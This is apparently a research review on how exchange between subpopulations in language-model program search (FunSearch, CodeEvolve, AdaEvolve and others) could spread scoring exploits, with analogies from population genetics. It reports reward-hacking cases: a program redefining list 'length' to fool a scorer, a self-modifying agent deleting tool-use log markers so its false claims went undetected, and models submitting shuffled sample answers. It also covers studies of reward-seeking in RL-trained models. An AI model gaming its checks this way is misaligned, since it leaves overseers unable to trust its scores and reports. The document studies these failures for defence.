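Adding exchange to separate search is worthwhile mainly when the search faces several hard choices in a row or when every subpopulation needs the result. For a single hard choice and a single final program, isolated runs may do just as well. The interval between exchanges should depend on how long a wrong choice takes to show in the score. Exchanging sooner spreads choices that scored well only by luck, and waiting much longer leaves subpopulations building on choices that can't lead to a good solution.

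Dividing a population helps less when selection always keeps the top members. In Bitbol and Schwab's model, the intermediate type must take over a subpopulation by chance, which cannot happen if the subpopulation never loses its best member. A first edit that lowers a program's score can still lead to a better program if the edited program survives in the middle of the ranking, or if it arises in a subpopulation where everything else scores even lower. Population-based training can also reach better solutions through worse ones, because networks can get worse and recover between selection steps. This may be part of why the slower groups in Multiple-Frequencies PBT did well on tasks with strong local optima.

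### Scoring exploits on the far side of a valley

None of these studies looked for scoring exploits, so this is an inference from their theory. Height on the landscape is the score, so a high-scoring exploit is a peak like any other. If reaching it requires an intermediate step that lowers the score, the conditions that help a population cross a valley to a real improvement should also help it reach the exploit.

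The exploit in the 50-point problem, which hides triangles among sets of points the scoring code does not check, takes two edits. The first renumbers the points so that the unchecked sets lie close together, but it disrupts the rest of the program and lowers the score from 130 to 120. The second fills those sets with triangles and raises the score to 160. In a single pool where most programs score about 130, a program with only the first edit would probably disappear. In a separate subpopulation whose best program scores 115, it would have the highest score, and its copies would give the second edit many chances to occur. The next exchange would then spread the finished exploit to every subpopulation, and it would also replace the honest program that scores 145.

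Dividing the population does not favor every exploit. If a single edit can produce an exploit, the search can find it without crossing a fitness valley, and rare exchange only slows its spread. An exploit that raises scores quickly but cannot be improved resembles the capped run of zeros. A mixed pool might converge on it early, while separate subpopulations that missed it could reach higher scores and replace it at a later exchange. This happens only if legitimate solutions eventually outscore the exploit.

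Cutting the connections between subpopulations would keep an exploit in the subpopulation where it arose, but it would not prevent the first discovery, because isolated subpopulations cross fitness valleys about as soon as connected ones. Researchers could test this by planting an exploit that needs two edits, the first of which lowers fitness, and counting the steps until it first appears in a mixed pool, in isolated subpopulations and in subpopulations with rare exchange.

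## Program search by language models in connected subpopulations

Most systems that use a language model to search for programs divide their population into subpopulations, because separate search followed by exchange can find better solutions to hard problems. Few experiments show how much the exchange adds. Programs that exploit flaws in the scoring are common in these systems, and the exchange rules affect how far an exploit could spread.

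### How a language model supplies variation

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with code that scores what the model writes. One of its tasks was to build a large admissible set, a collection of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that mathematicians use to construct sets of points with no three in a line. FunSearch evolved a short function that ranked all possible strings. Fixed code then added strings to the set in that order, skipping any that broke the rules.

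The language model was essential. With Google's Codey model, FunSearch found the complete set of 3,003 strings in two of five runs, each of about two million programs. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced the model with random insertions, deletions and changes of operations in the code, the best set was still at least 240 strings short after more than 50 million programs.

A language model's edits can also be much larger than the small changes that most theory assumes. On three mathematical problems in *CodeEvolve*, between 86% and 94% of edits replaced more than 80% of the parent's editable code. A rewrite that large might cross a fitness valley in one step, which would make separate subpopulations less necessary than the theory suggests. This is an inference, and a large rewrite may still use the parent's method.

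Improvements were also frequent. On two of the three problems, 12% to 13% of the edits meant to refine a program in the top quarter by score improved on it. Improving on a parent is easier than beating the best program in the population, but at these rates several improvements could easily spread and compete at the same time.

### One program from creation to migration

One of *CodeEvolve*'s tasks is to pack 32 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The system typically uses ten subpopulations. Suppose one of them holds 20 programs.

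About 80% of the time, the system tries to refine a strong program. It picks a parent with probability proportional to one divided by the program's rank, so the best program has a 28% chance and the tenth-best about 3%. The prompt contains the parent, the instructions that produced it, up to five of its ancestors, and two other programs from the same subpopulation as inspiration. The rest of the time, it picks a parent at random and has a second language model rewrite the instructions to encourage a different approach. It does this more often when progress stalls.

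The language model returns an edit, and the system runs the new program for up to 60 seconds in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited memory. A program that crashes scores zero. Otherwise, the program scores the sum of the radii and joins the subpopulation. It can also enter an archive, where it competes only with programs that have a similar score and running time. This method, called MAP-Elites, preserves unusual programs that would lose if all programs competed together.

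At the next exchange, the subpopulation copies about a tenth of its programs, taken from near the top of the ranking, to its two neighbors in a ring. It does not copy its best program, so that each subpopulation keeps something unique, and no program migrates more than once. If the new program ranks second, the subpopulation copies it. When the copy arrives, the system erases its link to its parent and treats it as the start of a new family tree.

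These restrictions would probably slow an exploit only a little. If the best program contains the exploit, that program cannot leave, but an edited child that keeps the exploit can rank second and migrate. The child's descendants count as new programs, so they can move to the next subpopulation. In a two-way ring of ten subpopulations, the farthest is only five migrations away.

### How the exchange rules differ

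The table compares four systems. *AdaEvolve* (2026) adjusts its search settings during a run, and *RankEvolve* (2026) searches for better ways to rank documents in a search engine.

| System | What moves | Where it goes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Best program of a surviving subpopulation | A subpopulation that has just been emptied | Every four hours |
| *CodeEvolve* | Top programs, except the best one | Both neighbors in a ring | At fixed intervals |
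| *AdaEvolve* | Best programs | The next subpopulation in a one-way ring | At fixed intervals |
| *RankEvolve* | Top programs, except past migrants | Adjacent subpopulations | At fixed intervals |

FunSearch, the oldest of the four, uses resets instead of migration. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of its ten subpopulations and restarts each one from the best program of a randomly chosen surviving subpopulation. If one subpopulation finds a program with a lasting lead in score, and every subpopulation that receives it ranks near the top by the next reset, the program's descendants would occupy all ten after about four resets on average, or 16 hours. Resets also delete more programs than migration, which leaves most of a subpopulation in place. If the lead came from an exploit, each reset would delete whole subpopulations of programs that don't use it.

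*AdaEvolve* adds a subpopulation when all the existing ones stall, starting it from a program drawn at random from the archive. It chooses which subpopulation to work on next by favoring those that have improved recently. It measures each gain against the best score anywhere in the population, so a rise from 100 to 110 counts for more than a rise from 1 to 1.5. A program that arrives by migration raises the receiving subpopulation's best score, but that rise does not count as a gain.

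This rule could reward exploits heavily. If the best score across all subpopulations is 100, an exploit that raised it to 200 would earn ten times as much credit as a genuine improvement to 110, and the system would then direct more of its search to the subpopulation that found the exploit. This follows from the formula, but the *AdaEvolve* experiments did not test it.

Novikov and colleagues explain that AlphaEvolve's program database draws on MAP-Elites and on models with subpopulations, but they do not give a migration schedule. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system released in 2025, also uses subpopulations. *AdaEvolve* describes it as aiming to need fewer programs by selecting parents better, rejecting some rewrites, and adapting its choice of language models, none of which depends on exchange between subpopulations.

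### When the prompt carries the exchange

A prompt that shows programs from several subpopulations is also a form of exchange, even if no program migrates. Agents in *AgenticEvolve* receive summaries from neighboring subpopulations, and they can also open any program in the archive, including those from distant subpopulations. The subpopulations are therefore more connected than the topology of scheduled exchange suggests. If agents use this access often, an idea can reach any subpopulation in one step.

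*Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (Li and Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes TopoFE, a system that uses a language model to write programs that compute new columns for a table of data, to help another model make predictions. Its five specialised subpopulations, including one for arithmetic and one for patterns over time, exchange material only through prompts. Exchange begins when a subpopulation's best score has risen by an average of 0.01 or less per generation over five generations. The system then prompts the language model to combine the top programs from the stalled subpopulation and one other into a hybrid. For example, a hybrid of arithmetic and time-based programs could divide average sales over the past week by sales three days ago.

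TopoFE learns which subpopulations make useful sources. Each possible connection has a weight *w*, which changes after a transfer according to

w_new = 0.7w + 0.3g,

where *g* is the gain in score. The system always chooses the source with the highest weight. All weights start at 0.25, so a source that produces a gain of 0.02 drops to 0.181 and falls behind sources that the system has not yet tried. Over time, the system favors connections whose transfers raised the score most. If one of those transfers carried an exploit, its gain would strengthen the connection in the same way as a real improvement.

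*AdaEvolve* can spread ideas even more widely. When all its subpopulations have nearly stopped improving, another language model reads the scoring code, the best program so far and a record of failed attempts, and proposes new tactics. The system then adds a tactic to the prompts for every subpopulation, so the idea can spread without migration. The instructions tell this model to work out from the scoring code what is "*actually* rewarded or penalized". That should help it suggest real improvements but could also lead it to loopholes, and a tactic based on a loophole would reach every subpopulation.

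### What the ablations show

Researchers test which parts of a system matter by removing or changing one part at a time, in experiments called ablations. The ablations on subpopulations are small, and some change several things at once.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared FunSearch's ten subpopulations with a single pool on the admissible-set problem. With up to about 2.5 million programs per run, the version with ten subpopulations found the full set in two of five runs, and the single pool found it in none of five. If the two versions were equally good, a split this favorable to the subpopulations would still occur by chance about 22% of the time. The comparison also can't distinguish the effect of exchange from the effect of separation, because the single pool removed both. Testing ten subpopulations without the resets that exchange programs between them would have isolated the effect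 of exchange.

Another FunSearch ablation put one earlier program in each prompt instead of two and succeeded in one of five runs. This removed recombination but not exchange, because FunSearch takes both programs from the same subpopulation. Five runs provide very little evidence on problems where success is rare. In another FunSearch task, for example, only four of 140 runs found the record set of 512 points.

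On the 32-circle problem, *CodeEvolve* compared subpopulations connected in a two-way ring, fully connected subpopulations, and subpopulations with no exchange. Only the ring beat AlphaEvolve's score of 2.93794, and full connection did only slightly better on average than no exchange. *CodeEvolve* concludes that migration is crucial but too much of it reduces diversity. This fits the theory that full connection can spread a wrong choice to every subpopulation before any of them finds a better one.

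The result is suggestive, but it comes from one problem on which the scores differ very little. The best solution from the full system, which uses the ring, scored 2.93957, 0.06% above AlphaEvolve's. Of three representative runs of that system, two beat AlphaEvolve and one fell 0.16% short. If each arrangement had three runs, two successes in one and none in the other would occur by chance about one time in five.

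*AdaEvolve* varied the number of subpopulations but kept migration in every version. The table shows average scores over three runs for packing 26 circles and for a signal-processing task (filtering noise from a changing signal). The main experiments allowed 100 new programs per run.

| Version | Circle packing | Signal processing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adds subpopulations when all stall | 2.629 | 0.718 |
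| Always two subpopulations | 2.619 | 0.551 |
| Always five subpopulations | 2.589 | 0.609 |
| Adds subpopulations but gets no new tactics | 2.521 | 0.548 |

Five subpopulations did worse than two on circle packing and somewhat better on signal processing, though the signal-processing scores varied too much between runs to be conclusive. With 100 programs, five subpopulations get only about 20 each, which may be too few to develop a good idea before the run ends. Removing the new tactics reduced performance the most on both tasks.

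The signal-processing results are weak evidence that adding subpopulations helps. One run that *AdaEvolve* describes in detail reached 0.7177 without adding any. The ablation's average of 0.718 may also be too high, because in the main results with GPT-5, 0.718 is the best run's score on this task and the average is 0.698.

*AdaEvolve* describes a circle-packing run in which migration spreads better layouts between subpopulations and further improvements follow. Without a matching run that had no migration, we cannot know whether those improvements depended on it.

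Comparisons between whole systems do not isolate the effect of exchange either. In *CodeEvolve*'s matched tests, ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system called OpenEvolve, and CodeEvolve averaged 2.532, 2.849 and 2.938 respectively on the 32-circle problem. All three used ten subpopulations, so having subpopulations cannot explain the gaps, but the systems differ in their prompts and parent selection as well as their exchange rules. The choice of language model can matter more than any of the arrangements in the table. In *AdaEvolve*'s tests on 26 circles, ShinkaEvolve averaged 2.464 with GPT-5 and 2.622 with Gemini 3 Pro, a difference about four times the gap between the best and worst of *AdaEvolve*'s three ways of setting the number of subpopulations.

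No one has shown that AlphaEvolve succeeds because of exchange between subpopulations. In their ablations, Novikov and colleagues removed other parts of the system, such as the evolutionary search as a whole and the context in the prompts, but they did not compare versions with and without migration.

A more convincing test would be cheap on a problem like circle packing. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 40% with reasonable reliability takes about 32 runs of each version. The best *CodeEvolve* run on 32 circles with an open model cost about $2, so comparing a single pool, isolated subpopulations and connected ones would cost roughly $200. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the cost of one experiment on FunSearch's admissible-set problem at $800 to $1,400, so comparing even two versions on that problem would cost at least $50,000.

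### Scoring exploits in practice

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often exploits arise in program search. Eleven mathematicians had access to AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. Before each search began, a language-model critic checked the setup for known ways to exploit the scoring. The critic caught many common problems, but exploits still often emerged during the search. One mathematician reported that when a search seemed to be going well, it often turned out to be exploiting the scoring.

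In one case, a program defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it, so scoring code that measured such a list would get a false answer. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the scoring function, but the program could still change what that function received, so protecting the scoring code from edits is not enough to prevent exploits.

The study does not give an exploit rate because its findings on exploits come from interviews and message logs. The mathematicians it describes often dealt with exploits by running a short exploratory search, watching for suspicious progress, then changing the setup and restarting. Restarting also removes the exploit from every subpopulation at once, as long as the new search doesn't start from the old programs.

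Zhang, Hu and colleagues documented another exploit in 2025 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents able to rewrite their own code. The researchers wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, for example to run tests. Their scoring code looked for markers that the agent's software wrote to a log when it used a tool. One agent removed the markers despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check could no longer detect false claims. The archive was not divided into subpopulations, so this example of an exploit by a self-modifying agent provides no evidence about migration.

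In a third case, *Frontis-MA1* (2026) trained language models to build machine-learning systems. On difficult tasks, some models, especially smaller early ones, shuffled the sample submission supplied with the task and handed it in as their answer. Their rewards quickly leveled off at a very low value. The researchers then had another language model inspect the code before it ran and penalize any exploit it found.

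This exploit arose during reinforcement learning, not in the project's evolutionary search, but the trained model later writes the programs for that search. If a model still produced such exploits after training, it could introduce them into any subpopulation, even if the subpopulations exchanged no programs. A shuffled submission would probably not take over, since a legitimate program that works should easily outscore it. An exploit that produced high scores would be harder to remove by selection.

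### Did the exploit migrate, or did the model find it again?

The claim that exchange spreads exploits in program search is still based on theory, because none of these studies measured an exploit moving from one subpopulation to another. Bäuerle and colleagues show that exploits are common but do not show how they spread, and the other two cases did not involve subpopulations.

It is hard to measure how exploits spread between subpopulations because the same language model usually writes the edits in all of them. If an exploit appears in two subpopulations, one may have received it from the other, or the model may have written it twice. Family trees can help distinguish these cases unless the system erases a migrant's ancestry on arrival, as *CodeEvolve* does. They may also miss an idea that crosses through a prompt. Researchers could run isolated subpopulations on the same flawed scoring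 code to estimate how often the model finds an exploit independently, then count how many more subpopulations acquire it when they are connected.

How many more subpopulations end up with the exploit because of exchange depends on how hard it is to find. Suppose each of ten isolated subpopulations has a 10% chance of finding it during a run, so on average one finds it. The chance that at least one finds it is 65%, so if exchange then spreads it to all ten before the run ends, the average can rise to about 6.5. If each has a 90% chance of finding it on its own, the average can rise only from nine to ten. If the chance is 0.1%, the exploit stays rare with or without exchange, appearing in at most about 1% of runs. Exchange therefore makes the largest difference for exploits of moderate difficulty, and cutting the connections would do little against an exploit that the language model finds easily.

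## What exchange does when subpopulations are selected for different things

Most of the systems described so far score every subpopulation by the same measure, so a variant that does well in one can do well in all of them. When subpopulations are selected for different things, a variant that raises the score in one may lower it in another, and exchange can carry it into subpopulations where selection works against it. Whether the variant spreads or dies out depends on how many migrants arrive and on whether the subpopulations that favor it also send out the most migrants.

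### Migration against local selection

Suppose a variant is common in one subpopulation but harmful in another, which keeps receiving migrants from the first. The variant's share of the receiving subpopulation is *q*. At each step, a member with the variant leaves 1 − *s* copies for every copy that a member without it leaves, where *s* is the variant's local disadvantage. Migrants, all of which carry the variant, then replace a randomly chosen share *m* of the members.

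Selection raises the share of members without the variant from 1 − *q* to (1 − *q*)/(1 − *sq*), and migration multiplies the result by 1 − *m*. The two effects cancel when 1 − *sq* = 1 − *m*, which gives

q = m/s.

With 1% migration and a 5% fitness disadvantage, the variant settles at 20% of the subpopulation. At each step, selection reduces its share to 19.2% and migration brings it back to 20%. Biologists call this migration-selection balance.

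The more a variant lowers the score, the rarer it becomes, but the subpopulation's average loss stays the same. That loss is the variant's reduction in score, *s*, times its frequency, *q*, which equals the migration rate, *m*. With 1% migration, the subpopulation loses 1% whether the variant lowers the score by 5% and settles at a frequency of 20% or lowers it by 50% and settles at 2%.

If *m* exceeds *s*, no such balance exists, because migrants arrive faster than selection can remove them. The locally favored alternative disappears, which biologists call swamping. With 10% migration and a 5% fitness disadvantage for the variant, the members without it halve in number about every 13 steps once they are rare.

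*A Few Stickleback Suffice for the Transport of Alleles to New Lakes* (Galloway, Cresko and Ralph, 2019) simulated this balance in stickleback, small fish that have repeatedly colonized lakes from the sea. The model had 5,000 fish in the ocean and 5,000 spread over 25 lakes, with a trait whose best value differed between the two habitats. A fish perfectly suited to one habitat had about 41% of the best possible fitness in the other. Migration rates between lakes and ocean ranged from 0.005% to 50% per generation across simulations. The fish adapted to their own habitats at every rate except the highest, at which migrants made up half of each population.

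Variants that suited lakes also persisted at low frequency in the ocean, where they were harmful, because migrants from the lakes kept bringing them in. They became useful when marine fish colonized 25 new lakes that appeared late in the simulation. At very low migration rates, fish in the new lakes had to wait for new mutations and took about 20,000 generations to adapt. A few migrants per generation from the old lakes to the ocean made adaptation much faster, and most of the useful variants arrived with the first colonists. A variant can therefore persist in a subpopulation that selects against it and later spread to places that favor it, and a scoring exploit could persist in the same way.

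Populations of models are much smaller and are often selected by rank, which changes the balance. One migrant every ten steps into a group of eight is about 1.25% migration per step. With a 5% disadvantage, the formula gives the migrant variant an average share of 25%, or two of the eight members. But if the system replaces the bottom quarter at every step, a migrant that ranks last locally disappears at the next step, however small its disadvantage, so the variant is present for only about one step in ten.

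This protection works only if the receiving subpopulation rescores migrants by its own standard. If a migrant keeps its score from the subpopulation it came from, an exploit that works only there could let it displace residents that do the task better.

### When the subpopulation that favors a variant exports the most

Unbalanced migration can also help a variant spread. Fruet, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Environment heterogeneity creates fast amplifiers of natural selection in graph-structured populations* by extending Abbara and Bitbol's model of subpopulations that alternate between growth and migration. In their version, the variant's advantage in subpopulation *i* is δᵢ*s*, where *s* is a baseline advantage and δᵢ measures how much the local environment strengthens or weakens it.

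As before, each cycle starts with about *K* members per subpopulation and a period of growth *t*. If the variant starts with a share *x*, growth changes its share to

x′ = x e^(δᵢst) / [1 + x(e^(δᵢst) − 1)].

The researchers placed a single copy of the variant in a random subpopulation and calculated its chance of fixation. They checked their formulas against 500,000 simulated runs for each setting. The networks they compared had the same average advantage, so any difference came from where the advantage lay, not its size.

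If every subpopulation sends as many migrants as it receives, location hardly matters. A variant's chance of fixation is about 2⟨δ⟩*st*, where ⟨δ⟩ is the average of the δᵢ, as in a well-mixed population. Maruyama's result that balanced migration doesn't change this chance therefore holds approximately even when environments differ. A more exact calculation for the fully connected network shows that uneven environments slightly increase a beneficial variant's chance of fixation.

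Location matters a great deal when migration is unbalanced. The table gives the average chance of fixation in two networks of five subpopulations, as a percentage of the chance in a well-mixed population with the same average advantage. In the star, migrants move from the hub to each leaf at four times the rate they move back. In the line, migrants move right at 1.5 times the rate they move left, so the left end is upstream. The figures follow from the model's equations for small advantages.

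| Network | Same advantage everywhere | Advantage only upstream | Advantage only downstream |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Star (the hub is upstream) | 64% | 160% | 40% |
| Line (the left end is upstream) | 77% | 147% | 29% |

When the advantage is the same everywhere, both networks suppress selection, as Abbara and Bitbol's theory predicts for frequent, unbalanced migration. When the advantage is concentrated upstream, they amplify selection instead. Upstream members contribute more to later generations across the network, so an advantage there produces more copies overall than an equal advantage downstream.

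Both fixation and extinction of the variant also took less time on average in a line with the advantage at the upstream end than in a fully connected network with the same average advantage. This is unusual because amplifiers of selection generally slow fixation. The star also combined amplification with faster fixation and extinction, but less strongly.

Fruet and colleagues also found a simple condition for a fully connected network with one special subpopulation. Let α̃ be the rate at which it sends migrants to each neighbor, divided by the rate at which any other subpopulation does. Let β be the variant's advantage there divided by its advantage elsewhere. If the special subpopulation exports more than the others (α̃ > 1), the network amplifies selection exactly when

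β > α̃.

Suppose there are five subpopulations and one exports at twice the usual rate. A variant with the same advantage everywhere has 90% of the chance of fixation it would have in a well-mixed population. If its advantage is twice as large in the high-export subpopulation as in the others, its chance equals the well-mixed value, and if the advantage is eight times as large there, its chance is 125% of that value. If the variant has an advantage only in the high-export subpopulation, its chance is 150% of the well-mixed value.

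In that last case, compared with its chance in a well-mixed population, a copy has 2.5 times the chance if it starts in the exporting subpopulation and 1.25 times if it starts elsewhere. The copy that starts elsewhere has no advantage where it begins, but its descendants can migrate into the exporting subpopulation, multiply there and spread again.

The effect occurs in many layouts. Fruet and colleagues tested every connected network of five subpopulations, with migration running mainly from subpopulations where the variant had a large advantage to those where it had a small one. All of these networks amplified selection except the ring and the fully connected network, in which migration was balanced. Amplification was strongest when the subpopulation that most favored the variant had few connections and the others were densely connected to each other. Other arrangements of migration and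 advantage often suppressed selection, and the researchers still consider suppression the more common effect of population structure.

Amplification can weaken in larger networks. In the star, it shrinks as the number of subpopulations grows if the average advantage and the contrast between environments are held constant. In a line where only the upstream end differs, amplification disappears beyond a moderate length.

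When migration is rare, a different mechanism can produce amplification. A variant must take over one subpopulation before it can spread. If its advantage there is well above 1/*K*, arriving members without the variant almost never displace it, so the subpopulation becomes a refuge from which members with the variant can keep migrating. This matters for variants with small advantages, since they can easily become less common elsewhere.

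The study mainly covers variants that are not harmful in any subpopulation, though their advantage may be large in one and zero in another. The results therefore do not directly show what happens to a variant that is beneficial in one subpopulation and harmful in another.

### Migration experiments with yeast and fruit flies

*Approximate Bayesian computational methods to estimate the strength of divergent selection* (Lukaszewicz, Issaka Salia and colleagues, 2024) describes a yeast experiment in which two environments could favor different variants. The researchers crossed a strain from a North American oak with one from an Australian vineyard. Half of the offspring evolved in a salt solution and half in a detergent.

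They used four treatments with three replicates each:

- no migration, with asexual reproduction only
- no migration, with sexual reproduction between growth periods
- 20% migration, with sexual reproduction
- 50% migration, with sexual reproduction

Each population went through four cycles of about 50 asexual generations followed by one generation of migration, sex or both. Comparing the two treatments without migration isolates the effect of sex, and comparing the three with sex isolates the effect of migration.

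The long intervals between exchanges give local selection time to work. If every migrant carried the locally harmful alternative, a favored variant would need an advantage of only about 0.45% per generation to survive 20% migration every 50 generations, and about 1.4% to survive 50% migration. A migration rate that looks high per exchange can therefore be modest when averaged over selection steps.

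Lukaszewicz and colleagues used simulated genomes, not measurements of how well the yeast grew, to test whether statistical methods could identify the selected variants and estimate their advantages. When the simulated recombination rate varied instead of staying fixed, the methods could not usefully distinguish the variants under selection from others. The study therefore offers a good design for testing migration against local selection, but it provides no evidence that 20% or 50% migration prevented the yeast from adapting.

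In a field experiment reported in *Insecticide resistance evolution and assisted gene flow interact to shape the evolution*, Prileson, Campagnari and colleagues (2026) kept populations of fruit flies in outdoor cages. The flies' food contained the insecticide spinosad at a dose that had killed half of the original flies in laboratory tests. The populations came from only 15 laboratory lines, so they had little genetic variety. After two generations on the insecticide, many flies had died.

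In one group of cages, the researchers then replaced 33% of the eggs with eggs from a more varied population, which was descended from 100 lines and had never encountered the insecticide. They did this in six additions over 11 days, about one fly generation. The immigrant eggs changed the genetic makeup of the cages without increasing the number of flies. A comparison group received no immigrants. Flies in both groups continued to eat treated food for roughly seven more generations.

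Resistance seemed to have side effects. Control flies, which had not evolved under the insecticide, withstood starvation better when raised at 18°C than at 25°C, as fruit flies normally do. Resistant flies that had received no varied immigrants did not withstand starvation better at the lower temperature. They also took about seven minutes longer than control flies to recover from a cold-induced coma when raised on ordinary food.

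The varied immigrants reduced several of these apparent side effects. On ordinary food, flies from cages that received immigrants recovered from the cold about ten minutes sooner than flies from cages that did not. On treated food, they laid more eggs at 25°C and withstood starvation better at 18°C. Resistance did not differ detectably between the two groups, even though the immigrants came from a population without it. Continued exposure probably gave selection time to remove many of the immigrants' susceptible variants, while mating allowed other useful variants to remain.

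The researchers collected eggs from eight cages in each group, but only four populations with immigrants and four without produced enough flies for the final tests. These populations may have been healthier than the ones that failed, so including the missing half could have changed the comparison. With so few populations, the researchers could also have missed a moderate loss of resistance. Prileson and colleagues call the side effects only "putatively" maladaptive because they judged them from traits such as cold recovery rather than measuring fitness directly.

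The experiment also changed exchange and variety together. It therefore shows that immigrants from a varied source can help a population narrowed by strong selection, but not that immigrants from any subpopulation would. The closest parallel in AI systems is a group that has come to score well on one measure but lost other abilities. Members of a group with a different history might restore those abilities, although copying whole programs, unlike mating, cannot separate an immigrant's useful parts from its harmful ones.

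### Exploits that work in one place or everywhere

Applying these results to scoring exploits is an inference from biology and theory. Two exploits from program search show how an advantage can be local or more general. In the 50-point problem, suppose five subpopulations use scoring code that checks different sets of three points for triangles. A program that hides triangles in sets its own scorer skips has only a local advantage, because other scorers will find some of them and deduct points. The program that redefined the "length" of a list has a much more general advantage, because it could exploit any scorer that measures its output by calling that function.

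Frequent exchange makes the average across subpopulations important. Under balanced migration, a variant's overall advantage is roughly the average of its local advantages and costs. If one subpopulation exports more, its score counts for more. In a fully connected network with one special exporter, the overall advantage is approximately

(α̃s₁ + s₂ + … + s_D) / (α̃ + D − 1),

where *s*₁ is the advantage in the exporting subpopulation and *s*₂ to *s*_D are the advantages in the others. This applies the model of Fruet and colleagues to variants that are harmful in some places, which their study did not. It assumes that selection changes the subpopulations slowly compared with the rate at which exchange mixes them.

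Suppose one exploit gives a 5% advantage in its home subpopulation and a 1% disadvantage in each of the other four. Another gives a 1% advantage in all five. The table shows each exploit's overall advantage when migration is balanced and when one subpopulation exports at four times the usual rate.

| Exploit | Balanced migration | Home is the main exporter | Another subpopulation is the main exporter |
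|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Local: +5% at home, −1% elsewhere | 0.2% | 2% | −0.25% |
| General: +1% everywhere | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The local exploit has a larger overall advantage than the general exploit only when its home subpopulation is the main exporter. It can then spread through four subpopulations that all select against it. If another subpopulation exports the most, selection eventually removes the local exploit, even though it still works well in its home subpopulation. The general exploit does equally well in every arrangement because no scorer penalizes it.

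When exchange is rare, averaging no longer applies, and selection in each subpopulation depends mostly on its own score. A local exploit then tends to stay common where it works and rare elsewhere, as in migration-selection balance. A general exploit can still take over each subpopulation it reaches, and rare exchange only delays its spread.

The asymmetric migration rule in Multiple-Frequencies PBT is a partial example of keeping a trait favored in some groups from spreading to others. Greedy hyperparameters gain most in groups that select often, and the rule stops those groups from passing them to groups that select less often.

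Other rules could create the dangerous arrangement by themselves. TopoFE, for example, favors sources whose past transfers raised the receiver's score. An exploit that works only in its home subpopulation would not benefit from this rule, because it would lower the receiver's score. But an exploit that also works in a few other subpopulations could make its home a preferred source, increasing the outflow from the subpopulation where it had done best.

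Choosing exporters by raw score would be riskier when subpopulations use different scorers. A faulty scorer may give an exploit 1,000 points while a sound scorer gives the best honest solution 150. A system that compares those scores directly would make the subpopulation with the faulty scorer the main exporter. None of the program searches described earlier tested this case.

Differences between scorers can protect a population against exploits that fool only some of them, but they also favor exploits that fool every scorer. Once such an exploit has spread, high scores from several subpopulations are no longer independent evidence that a program does the task. The protection depends on the scorers having different flaws, so five copies of the same faulty checking function would provide none.

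### Varied training and strategies that transfer

A related argument applies to a single model trained by reinforcement learning on many tasks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same amount of compute favors strategies that work across environments. Reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on it, is one such strategy.

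Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, split evenly between environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be practiced in at most 1,000 attempts if there are ten environments, and at most ten if there are 1,000. A strategy that transfers perfectly between environments can benefit from all 10,000 attempts in both cases. Adding environments therefore weakens the local tricks without reducing practice for the general strategy.

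*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same idea, tracks how often a model uses reward-seeking reasoning and how well it performs with and without that reasoning. On a single task, reward-seeking wins if it starts with a large enough skill advantage or improves fast enough to catch up. Adding tasks speeds up learning through transfer. If reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills, enough task variety can make it win even when it starts out very rare, though the rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes.

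The toy model leaves out several things that could change the result. For example, it assumes that improving at a task without thinking about reward does not improve reward-seeking performance. One reader objected that it also ignores how hard each strategy is to learn. If reward-seeking depends on ordinary skill in every task, a model might do better to develop that skill directly than to learn an extra layer of reasoning. *Physics of RL* proposes testing the assumptions in small, controlled training runs before applying them to the largest models.

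The comparison with subpopulations has limits. Training a single model changes one shared set of weights, so what it learns in one environment can immediately affect its behavior in another, without any migration. Reward-seeking also differs from a scoring exploit because a reward-seeking model may do the intended task well when the scorer is sound. But the same habit could help it find a different exploit in each flawed scorer, so the habit could be general even if each exploit works on only one scorer.

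Evidence on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this in Olmo 3, an open model, by comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

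Both studies compared models with different amounts of reinforcement learning, so neither tests whether variety itself favors reward-seeking. Testing that would require training copies of one model with the same compute but different numbers of environments. A population version of the experiment could plant one local and one general exploit at the start, then vary how many different scorers the subpopulations use while keeping the number of members and the exchange rate constant.

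## How traits nobody selected for spread with those that score well

A trait that doesn't raise the score can still spread if it is more common among the members that leave the most copies. In the early 1970s, the geneticist George Price published an equation that measures this effect for any trait.

### The Price equation

Suppose a population holds four models, and only the first has a particular trait, such as leaving stray files on the disk. The system replaces the four with two copies of the first, one each of the second and third, and none of the fourth. Selection has raised the trait's frequency from 25% to 50%.

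Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the Price equation in a form equivalent to

Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + Σ qᵢ(z′ᵢ − zᵢ).

Here *z* is 1 for a member with the trait and 0 for a member without it, so the average z̄ is the trait's frequency. *w* is the number of copies a member leaves, and w̄ is the population average. In the last term, *qᵢ* is the share of the next generation that comes from member *i*, and *z′ᵢ* is the average of *z* among that member's copies.

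The covariance is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *z*. The average of *w* × *z* is 2/4, or 0.5, and the product of the averages is 1 × 0.25, so the covariance is 0.25. Since w̄ is 1, this accounts for the whole rise of 25 percentage points. The last term is zero because the copies are exact. If a language model edited each copy and removed the trait one time in ten, the last term would be −0.05 and the frequency would reach only 45%.

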